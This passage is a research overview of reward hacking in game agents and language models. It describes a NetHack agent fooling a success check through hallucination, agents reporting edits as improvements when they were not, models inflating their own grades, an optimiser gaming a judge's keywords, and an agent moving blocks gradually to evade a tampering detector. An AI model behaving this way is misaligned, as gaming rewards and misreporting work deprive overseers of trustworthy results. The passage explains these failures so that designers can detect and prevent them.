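If the two numbers are equal, P is 50%. If r₁ is greater by 1, P is about 73%, and if it is greater by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers to make these probabilities fit Llama 2's choices as closely as possible. When Llama 2 expresses no preference, training moves the two numbers closer together.

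Llama 2 received one line of text from each moment, without the map or the character's health. In one example from Klissarov and colleagues, it compared a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet with the message "It's solid stone." It chose the first message because stairs offered a chance to go deeper into the dungeon, but this staircase led up. The reasoning was wrong, though the choice may have been right anyway, since the helmet could be useful.

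The researchers set the reward to zero for the lower-rated half of the messages to reduce noise. To discourage repetition, they divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the full reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so endless repetition earns about 1.2 times as much in total as the first appearance alone. When they left this division out, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to obtain armour and weapons that its limited set of actions didn't let it use.

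An agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences achieved a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score itself. It also lived longer and killed more monsters, while the agent trained on the score hurried down into levels that were too dangerous for it. Part of the advantage probably comes from earlier rewards. Llama 2 rated opening a door highly because doors often lead somewhere useful, so the agent was rewarded long before it found what was behind it.

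Llama 2's preferences also reflected an ordinary human reluctance to harm pets. Each NetHack character starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained on Llama 2's preferences. This depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to favour combat, the agent killed two and a half times as many monsters, but the reward for attacking the pet also rose.

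### The hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues also tried the method on the much harder task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The NetHack Learning Environment gives a reward of 50 for reaching her and nothing before that. No agent had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. With Llama 2's preferences added to the game's reward, the new agent succeeded in about 30% of its games, though Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.

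When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a kind of monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made the character hallucinate. In this state, NetHack displays monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures.
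3. It found another monster and stood near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked.
4. If the character survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle.

The program that checked for success looked at what the screen displayed next to the character. It found an Oracle there, recorded a success and gave the reward.

That final check was code written by people, and it counted something that looked like the Oracle as the Oracle herself. The agent's behavior comes close to reward tampering because it changed the check's input, although it did so entirely within the rules of NetHack. Llama 2 was not involved in the check. It had compared messages before training began and was not shown the new agent's play.

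Llama 2's preferences made the agent good enough to find the loophole. An agent trained only on the game's reward never learned to exploit it, but never reached the real Oracle either. The preferences taught the first agent to survive and fight, and may also have taught it to eat, since an offer to eat a corpse was among the highest-rated messages.

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards which each produce acceptable behaviour alone produce unwanted behaviour together. The loophole was already in the game's reward, although the name implies that both rewards are equally responsible. The agent trained on the game's reward alone was probably too weak to find it. If so, this is another example of a flaw that stays hidden until the agent becomes more capable.

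Two changes stopped the behaviour. In one, the researchers reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without meaningfully changing its meaning, and the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. This wasn't a reliable fix, because nobody could have predicted the effect from the two prompts, and the loophole was still there. In the other, they changed the check so that success counted only if the character wasn't hallucinating. The agent still succeeded in some games, though less often than before.

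The researchers would have found the problem sooner if they had listed a simple independent measure, the deepest level reached, next to each success, because that level was 1 in nearly every successful game.

### How often agents are right about their own work

The Oracle case shows that a success check can fail, but not how often an agent misjudges its own results. Two studies from 2026 measured this by comparing an agent's verdict with a test that the agent couldn't influence. Neither study is about games, so their error rates don't carry over directly to game-playing agents.

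Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as the length of the text and the number of steps in the form. It ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach. After each edit, one of three judges decided whether to keep it:

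- The agent's own verdict, based on its report of what it had changed.
- A stronger language model, which read the edited files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to be critical and to reject an edit unless there was evidence for it.
- An outside check, which kept an edit only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

Each arrangement ran three times with six edits per run, for 54 edits in total. The agent claimed an improvement every time, but 56% of the edits left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them.

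| Judge | Useless or harmful edits it kept | Real improvements it rejected | Average final sign-ups (33.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The outside check | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The outside check makes no mistakes here by definition, because the same simulator determines what counts as an improvement. Of the nine edits the stronger model kept, four had reduced sign-ups. For example, it approved a new banner and list of benefits, which made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23. Its reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design, but the files contained no information about how these particular visitors would react.

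In one run, the agent's first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and its next three reduced them to 91. The agent described all six as improvements. Plausible edits usually helped while there were obvious faults to fix, but once those faults were gone, equally plausible edits could do harm.

Park and Choi then repeated the test with a task whose requirements the judge could check by reading the page, such as an email box and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model made no errors. The agent, judging its own work, was still wrong about half of the edits it approved, because it claimed progress without checking the requirements. A better judge therefore helps only if it receives enough evidence to decide.

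Game tasks differ in the same way. A competent judge should correctly report whether a character is holding a key, because the game state shows it. But the judge can only offer an opinion, based on what usually works, about whether buying a particular sword makes winning more likely, since that isn't visible in the game state.

An outside check can also miss something that matters. When the agent removed the email confirmation step, sign-ups rose and the change passed the outside check. The stronger model objected that the extra sign-ups would be unverified, a reasonable concern that the simulator did not account for. The study is a small pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement, so a larger test could easily rank the arrangements differently by final sign-ups.

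Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve computing tasks by typing commands. For each attempt, language models found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution and recorded the result of the agent's own checks. The researchers then recreated that solution in a fresh copy of the system and ran the official test on it. They report these averages:

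- The agents checked their first solution 99.53% of the time.
- When a check reported an error, the solution really was wrong 92.65% of the time.
- The checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions.
- When a check found no error, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time.
- The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they had found.

A pass was weak evidence that a solution was right because most of the first solutions were wrong. If 30 out of 100 solutions are right, then at the reported rates the agent's check passes about 27 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, so only about half of the passes are correct. If 90 out of 100 were right, the same check would pass about 81 right solutions and 4 wrong ones, and 95% of the passes would be correct. An agent's approval of its own work is therefore least reliable on tasks it usually fails, which is also where a designer most needs an accurate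 check.

Self-checking still helped, as average accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the attempt. Luo and colleagues also had a stronger model take over after a smaller model's first solution and demonstrate how to check and repair it. Training three smaller models on these demonstrations raised their success rates by 9.74 to 16.85 points.

### When nobody states the goal

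In the examples so far, the agent or its judge knew what the task was, even if the judgement was poor. By contrast, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize made up of small, unfamiliar games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out how to win.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the player sees, on each turn, one or more coloured grids of 64 by 64 squares, the available actions and the number of levels completed. In a game called FT09, for example, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The benchmark gives credit only for completed levels, so an agent that efficiently pursues the wrong goal scores nothing. It gives less credit if the player used more actions than people did, and it counts later levels more heavily.

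The completed-level count also gives the agent an outside check on its theory of the game. *OPINE-World* (2026) includes the log of an agent that thought it had to fill three cups to win a game. Before acting, it wrote down that its plan would fill all of them. The plan did fill them, but the reward stayed at 0. The agent checked that it hadn't run out of moves and concluded that filling the cups was not how to win. A judge asked only whether all the cups were full would have declared the task finished.

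Other agents have held on to their mistakes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% earlier in 2026, and compares the models' moves with their written reasoning. The models often noticed correctly what an action did but didn't work out the general rule behind it. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes GPT-5.5 mistaking an unknown game for Breakout. A model that makes this mistake will presumably try to hit things with a ball, even if the game requires something else.

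The Decoder also describes how Opus 4.7 completed a level by chance and took this as confirmation of its false theory of the game. The game correctly signalled that the level was complete, but the model wrongly attributed the success to its theory, much as Eurisko attributed losses to the range of its energy guns when the enemy's armour had caused them. A designer could reduce this kind of error by having the agent state in advance what its theory predicts, as the agent with the cups did, and test the prediction again on the next level.

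Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work.

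OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes a threefold gain to two settings. It also says that ARC Prize prefers a simple harness because this makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer, while commercial developers adapt the harness to each model.

The harness may also affect whether an agent notices that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Short notes could keep a conclusion, such as "fill the cups", but lose the observations behind it. An agent that can still see those observations is more likely to notice if the conclusion is wrong.

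## When the agent's own grade becomes its reward

Voyager used self-checks to choose which programs to add to its library, but they didn't change GPT-4, so a wrong verdict led at most to a wasted attempt or a faulty skill. When a training program uses the verdict as a reward, it makes the network more likely to repeat whatever came before a good verdict. SIMA 2 trains this way, though a separate Gemini model gives the scores. If the model that plays also grades its own play, its reward can rise because it plays better or because it grades more generously. Grading more generously is usually much easier, since a grade is only a few characters of text.

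### Why a perfect grade beats honest work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a short proof that grading oneself generously is the best policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof makes three assumptions:

1. Some action brings a reward of 1 whatever the situation. For a self-grading model, this action is writing down a grade of 1.
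2. Honest work brings less than 1 on average, at most some number r.
3. The action that brings 1 is available at every step.

An agent that gives itself 1 on every step has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no reward exceeds 1. An agent that works honestly on the first step and then does whatever is best gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

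1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r

which is greater than 0. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, for example, the returns are 10 and 9.8.

The proof covers only the grade. A good summary and a line of nonsense earn the same reward if both get a grade of 1. This doesn't teach the model to work badly, but the reward no longer depends on the work, so nothing in training keeps the work good. Samuel's checkers program avoided this problem by keeping the weight for pieces fixed, while Eurisko's self-crediting rule exploited it.

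The second assumption fails if the agent does its task perfectly, because an honest grade is then also 1. The third often fails in games, since the agent can't grade any more steps once its character dies. An agent that grades itself 1 on every step therefore receives a survival reward of 1 per step, and its best policy is to stay alive as long as possible. A single grade at the end of each game would avoid this side effect but not the inflated grade.

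### Two models that graded themselves

A proof about the best policy doesn't show that training will find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. An outside program graded the answers. For the summaries it used ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

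| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside grade |
| Self-grade ignored | Yes | The outside grade |
| Self-grade as reward | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions used the same prompt, so only the reward can explain a difference between them.

On summarisation, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they were the reward and by about 0.55 when training ignored them. On the film reviews, they exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 when they were the reward. When training ignored the self-grades, they were close to accuracy or below it on both the reviews and the arithmetic.

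The 0.55 shows that much of the gap on summaries doesn't come from the reward. Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence, but part of it may be a difference of scale. ROUGE gives low scores to many good summaries, so a model that rates a decent summary at 0.7 isn't necessarily overrating it. The outside grades are better evidence of harm. When Llama's own grade was its reward, its summaries scored only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition, while its reward climbed to about 0.95.

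Having clear right answers didn't fully prevent grade inflation, as Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, though it still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model can treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward. But the reward from the model's own grade doesn't depend on the answer, so Mistral may just have kept the arithmetic ability it already had.

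In each attempt, the model wrote one answer and then one grade, and it could cheat only by writing a high number. Neither model played a game. The experiment is good evidence that small models learn to inflate their grades when those grades are their reward, but it doesn't show how often a game agent would learn to mislead a separate judge. The most useful result for a designer is probably that inflation was worst on the summaries, which have no clear right answer, much like the question "How well did you explore?"

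### Learning from agreement and confidence

A model can learn from its own judgement for a while if it can't set its reward directly. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. Answers that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0, so training needed no answer key.

This works because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and scatters its mistakes over many different answers, the right answer is still the most common one. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well at its peak as one trained on the true answers, and on all three it roughly doubled its original accuracy on new problems.

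On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behavior maximizes the reward, since 32 identical answers always agree. In a science example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer, as it did for an unrelated problem about a wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned the full reward.

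The vote can also go wrong on a single problem. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, training reinforces the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this kind of reward, the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start approaches 1, whether or not it is right.

Another method rewards confidence directly. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which measures how sharply the model's predictions for each next word favour some words over others. The average of this measure over the whole answer is the only reward. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, found that Intuitor at first improved all three models they trained. Later, confidence kept rising while accuracy fell, and two of the models reached zero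 accuracy on the validation problems.

Their own method is more selective:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. For each answer, the program sorts the confidence values of the individual words from highest to lowest.
3. It compares the answers at several points along these sorted lists, so a few very confident words can't decide the result.
4. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. If all the answers earn the same, the program skips the problem.

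The table shows average accuracy in per cent on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. The selective method's figures come from the end of training, while those for the other two trained versions come from the point at which they did best on a validation set, which gives them an advantage.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | Selective method | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
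| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |

On both Qwen models, the selective method did better than training on true answers. This is one paper with small models, but it shows that a model can learn something useful from its own internal feedback, and that a decline isn't inevitable within an ordinary training run.

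Researchers still disagree about what prevents the collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall across many methods that reward confidence or agreement. They argue that all of these methods sharpen the model's existing preferences, which helps only if its initial confidence correlates with correctness. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when all the initial preferences were wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to the way training on one problem changes the model's answers to others, and reports that initially confident models never collapsed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) kept training stable by also taking votes on reworded versions of each question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says the question of when such training works "remains unsettled".

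A game agent could also learn from agreement if a program put many copies of it in the same position and rewarded the most common move. If most copies preferred to stay on NetHack's first level, training would make nearly all of them prefer it. Pressing the same key in every position would be the equivalent of answering 0 to every question. Majority voting is most attractive where nobody knows the right answers, but a game usually provides at least some outcomes that aren't decided by the agent's votes.

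### A separate judge and its favourite words

If a separate, unchanging model gives the grade, the agent can't raise its reward just by writing a higher number. But when a language model judges an attempt on several qualities, nobody can see how much each one counts toward the grade, and the grade may partly depend on things the designer doesn't care about.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from contract-review software. An optimiser rewrote the reviewing agent's instructions, and a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human experts. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. Nobody had given the optimiser this information, but it kept whatever scored well and ended up instructing the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although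 the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts.

A game agent that writes a report for its judge could learn the same trick and describe every attempt as careful exploration. Removing the report, as ACES removed the comments from its puzzles, prevents this. The judge may still prefer certain kinds of footage, such as a character who moves smoothly or keeps opening the map.

Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't help much. Wahi tested a judge of code quality on 54 software repositories. The judge initially matched the reference score for 46.3% of them, and agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% through four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, or 28 repositories, compared with 25 at the start and 23 in the round before, so the gain could easily be luck. A model tuned on human scores supplied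 39 of the 54 reference scores.

The software around a judge can also fail. In an early version, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the evaluation program filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been (an average error of 0.92 points, down from 0.96), so the program selected the broken judge as an improvement.

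### Judges that favour their own work

A designer might use a second copy of the playing model as the judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how fair such a judge is. They had 12 models write computer programs and then judge, test by test, whether each program would pass. Running the tests gave the true results. For each judge they calculated

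ratio = (how often it wrongly passes its own failures) / (how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures)

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, GPT-oss-120B's about 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's about 1.8, while Gemma 3 27B's was close to 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a designer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the judge with the strongest bias towards itself. Because GPT-5 made so few mistakes, both kinds of error compared in its ratio were fairly rare.

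The bias may come from repeated mistakes rather than from a preference in the ordinary sense. A model that misreads a problem when it writes a program is likely to misread it again when it judges the result. In a game, if an agent wrongly treats filling three cups as required, a copy that makes the same mistake would give it a good grade for filling them.

The evidence varies between tasks. Only two of the 12 models showed a statistically clear bias towards themselves when judging whether answers had followed simple instructions. On medical conversations, self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points, although Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with itself than with others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of an earlier experiment, finds that models tend to prefer text written by models but detects no extra preference for their own. *Who Judges Matters*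 (2026) points to studies where a simple comparison confuses bias with real differences in quality. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem on the programming tasks by counting only verdicts that the tests prove wrong.

A judge from another company should share fewer mistakes with the player, though studies have found that judges favour models that behave like them. On the instruction-following task, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

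### Letting the game overrule the judge

Wahi's main remedy is to add checks in ordinary code that a language model can't override. A change to the agent's instructions is made only if it passes these checks and the language model also approves it, and it is kept only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the code-based rules blocked or reversed 13 changes, one of which would have cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

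For a game agent, the rule could be

reward = fact × judge's score

where the fact is 1 if the game confirms the result and 0 otherwise. If the task is to build a good shelter, the program checks that a shelter exists and the judge rates how good it is. An agent that learns to impress the judge without building anything earns nothing. It can still exploit the judge's tastes among real shelters, so the facts should cover as much of the aim as the game can confirm.

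This remedy requires access to the game's internal state. The check must also use the right facts, since the agent that hallucinated the Oracle in NetHack fooled a check written in code.

### Three ways to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) classifies reward tampering by what the agent changes. Its running example is a game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. On each step, the agent's reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

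| What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward function | It alters the program so that rocks count as diamonds |
| The feedback that trains the reward function | It stops the user from correcting a mistake in the reward |
| The input to the reward function | It puts a picture of diamonds in front of the camera |

The hallucinated Oracle fits the last row most closely. A self-grading model can control its reward without breaking into any system, because its designer lets it write the reward.

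Everitt and Hutter draw a diagram of what influences what to find where an agent could gain by tampering. If an arrow leads from the agent's action to some part of the reward process, and another leads from there to the agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to change that part. Each of their remedies removes such a path.

One way to stop an agent from tampering with its reward function is to keep the function out of reach, as the NetHack Challenge did with separate containers. Everitt and Hutter don't expect this to work forever, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers. They prefer to change what the agent maximises. In one of their proposals, the agent predicts the result of each plan and scores it with its present reward function. Suppose a plan puts three rocks in the goal area and alters the program to count them as diamonds. The altered program would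 give this result a reward of 3, but the present one gives it −3, so the agent has no reason to choose the plan.

This proposal helps only if the present reward function is a good one. It can also give the agent a reason to resist its designer's corrections, since a corrected agent would pursue outcomes that the present function scores lower. Everitt and Hutter therefore require at least that the agent have no incentive to prevent such corrections.

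### Steering what the agent learns to value

Some agents start without a fixed reward function and learn what to value during play, for example by asking a person or a judge. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues show in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* how such an agent can get more reward by influencing the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who asks a parent which career to follow. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Either answer settles which career is right, so the child can decide this by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with.

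A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother costs 1.

| | If banking is right | If medicine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

The agent asks the mother because that makes banking the right career and brings a reward of 9, while asking the father makes medicine the right career and brings a reward of 1. It does this even though asking the father is better in both columns.

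In another version, an agent on a small grid can walk to some money or to a stethoscope, and both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asks, it counts each career as half right. It therefore avoids asking and takes the money, which it values at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). By the parents' standard, the money is worth nothing, so the agent has only lost 0.1. A game agent that can decide when to call its judge could likewise learn to leave its worst moments ungraded.

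An agent can influence how it is rewarded without changing which outcomes are rewarded on average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess player whose colour depends on a coin toss. Normally the player earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. A win for each colour is still rewarded half the time, so the process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

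The stronger requirement is that the process should be *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference with a reward written on paper in an envelope:

- If the agent must maximise the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago, it can't influence it.
- If it must maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own.
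- If it must maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it can still write its own message, but doing so gains it nothing.

The third version needs a reliable way to work out what would have happened. The first is easy to build. A designer can come close to it by fixing the judge, its instructions and when it grades before training begins, but this gives up flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs.

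### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an agent may be able to corrupt its feedback and proposes a way to keep training from reinforcing that behavior. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for a grade on the other, and training changes only the probability of the graded action.

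Suppose an agent chooses to gather apples half the time and to push a block the other half. Gathering apples deserves a grade of 1. Pushing the block deserves 0 but adds 100 to the next grade.

| Method | Average grade for gathering | Average grade for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the action taken | 1 | 100 |
| Grade an independent action | 51 | 50 |

In the second row, the false 100 appears half the time whichever action is graded, so it adds 50 to both averages and the difference between them stays at its true value of 1. More generally, if d(k) is the deserved grade for action k and c is the corruption, the average grade is d(k) + E[c], where E[c] is the same for every k.

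Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored each grade as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the grade the agent saw was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
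| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental. Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval, which grades each action on its long-term merits and lets the agent maximise only its next grade. This agent tampered when it came across a chance to, but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%.

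In an earlier test on an agent that had not trained against it, the detector missed no tampering. The agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered undetected.

Decoupling works only if corruption changes every grade by the same amount. Pushing a block can change all grades equally, but a judge's bias toward certain words raises only the grades of answers that contain them. An agent that requests a grade for such an answer gets the inflated grade whatever action it takes. Decoupled approval therefore wouldn't have stopped Wahi's optimiser, and it can't correct a judge that makes the same mistakes as the player.

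It also needs accurate grades of each action's long-term value. In the experiment, these came from a network that had already learned the game from its uncorrupted rewards, and a designer who had such a network would have little reason to train another agent.

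## Checking a specification before and during training

For most of the agents described so far, the designers discovered a faulty reward by watching the trained agent. They could have found many of these faults earlier, some before any training.

### Scoring scripted players first

A reward function is a program, so a designer can test it on scripted play without training an agent. The designer writes a few short scripts that play in unwanted ways and one that plays as intended, then calculates the return of each. If an unwanted script earns a higher return than the intended one, an agent that maximises its return won't play as intended.

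In an invented dungeon game, the player has 1,000 steps to find a lamp and carry it out. The first draft of the reward gives 0.05 for each step alive, 1 for each monster killed, 10 for leaving with the lamp and −1 for dying. The discount factor γ is 0.99. A nest near the start produces a new monster every 20 steps. A script that plays as intended kills monsters at steps 40, 80 and 120 and leaves with the lamp at step 150.

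| Scripted player | First draft | No reward for staying alive | The same, and the lamp gives 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still until time runs out | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumps into a pit on step 5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Kills monsters at the nest until time runs out | 9.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Stays at the nest for 100 steps, then plays honestly | 8.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Plays honestly | 7.6 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

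The first draft fails because both players that use the nest beat the honest one. Removing the survival reward, which also rewards the player who stands still, does not fix this, because a player that uses the nest still wins. The honest player comes first only when the lamp gives 20.

The repair works on this map, but it would fail on a bigger one where the way out takes more than about 185 steps. Discounting would then shrink the reward for the lamp so much that staying at the nest again earns more. A designer should therefore run the scripts on the largest level, and with an honest player as slow as a half-trained agent. Rewarding only the first three kills would raise the limit to about 300 steps. Beyond that, a player that first spends 100 steps at the nest would earn more.

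The same check works on a language model used as a judge. Before the model grades any training, the designer can show it a recording of the player who stands still, with a summary that claims careful exploration. If the model grades this well, the agent may learn to write such summaries.

A scripted check finds only the exploits that somebody thought of. For example, nobody would have thought to script a NetHack player that eats a mold to hallucinate the Oracle. The check can show that honest play scores higher than the listed exploits, but not that an agent will learn to play honestly. Still, it takes an afternoon and would have caught the circling boat, the healing loop and the regrowing shields.

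### Plotting the reward against the aim

Once training starts, the designer should save a copy of the agent at regular intervals, have each copy play a set of levels kept out of training, and plot the average return and the independent measure over time. In the invented dungeon, the independent measure is the share of games in which the agent leaves with the lamp. If the return rises from 3.0 to 4.4 while that share falls from 35% to 4%, the agent has learned to earn more reward without leaving with the lamp, and the saved copies show roughly when the change happened.

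The training loss, the error that the learning algorithm tries to reduce, can't replace the second curve. *EvalStop*, a proposal for services that train many language models on shared computers, describes the loss as falling steadily throughout reward hacking, while results on outside tests diverge from the reward.

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) found that agents usually began to exploit their rewards in the middle of training, between about the 200th and 800th episode. In 67% of cases the exploit developed gradually, over 200 episodes or more, but in 24% it took over within 10 to 20 episodes. In the remaining 9% it came and went, so a designer who tests only the final agent could miss it.

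When the curves diverge, the next step is to watch replays, starting with the episodes that earned the highest reward. Replays can also mislead. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues. In a game, the designer can replay an episode from a second camera or with hidden parts of the map revealed.

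A language model can read the logs of thousands of replays, which are too many for people to watch. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems that they could easily cheat on, for instance by editing the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at spotting the clear cases, and adding tests that the agents had never seen helped very little. The judge did better than the results in the previous sections would suggest, probably because an edited test file is easy to see in the log. By contrast, when a NetHack agent stays on the first level, no single move looks like cheating.

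### Auditing the agent's own grades

If the agent or another model grades the attempts, rewards may rise because the grading becomes more generous, as happened with the models that graded their own summaries. The designer can measure this by sampling attempts at random and comparing each grade with the game state.

The sample needs to be bigger than it might seem. If 12 of 100 attempts that the judge passed are failures, the actual share of false passes is probably between about 6% and 18%. If none of 60 are failures, the actual share could still be as high as 5%.

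Changes in the share of attempts that the judge wrongly passes matter more than its level. If the share rises from 5% to 20% during training, the agent is probably learning to exploit the judge's errors. A steady 12% is a smaller problem. The designer should also audit some of the attempts that the judge failed, because rejecting good work teaches the agent to avoid it. The designer can't make these checks for a question like "How well did you explore?" without first turning part of it into something the game records, such as rooms entered.

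### Stress-testing the evaluator

Shihab and colleagues offer a way to test the evaluator itself, meaning whatever produces the score. An evaluator stress test works like this:

1. Change something that the aim doesn't depend on, such as the formatting of an answer or a bug in a game's physics.
2. Check that the change has left the substance of the task alone.
3. Score the agent again. If its score drops sharply, the score depended on the thing that should not have mattered.

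In CoastRunners, a designer could make the targets reappear at slightly irregular times. The boat circling in the lagoon would lose much of its score because it times its circle to the targets, while a boat that races to the finish would lose almost nothing.

Shihab and colleagues tested a reward-hacking detector on 2,156 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Experts had labelled 21.3% of the episodes as reward hacking. The detector caught 81.7% of these, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. On 1,200 examples from language models, it caught 78.6% of the reward hacking, and 74.2% of its alarms were correct.

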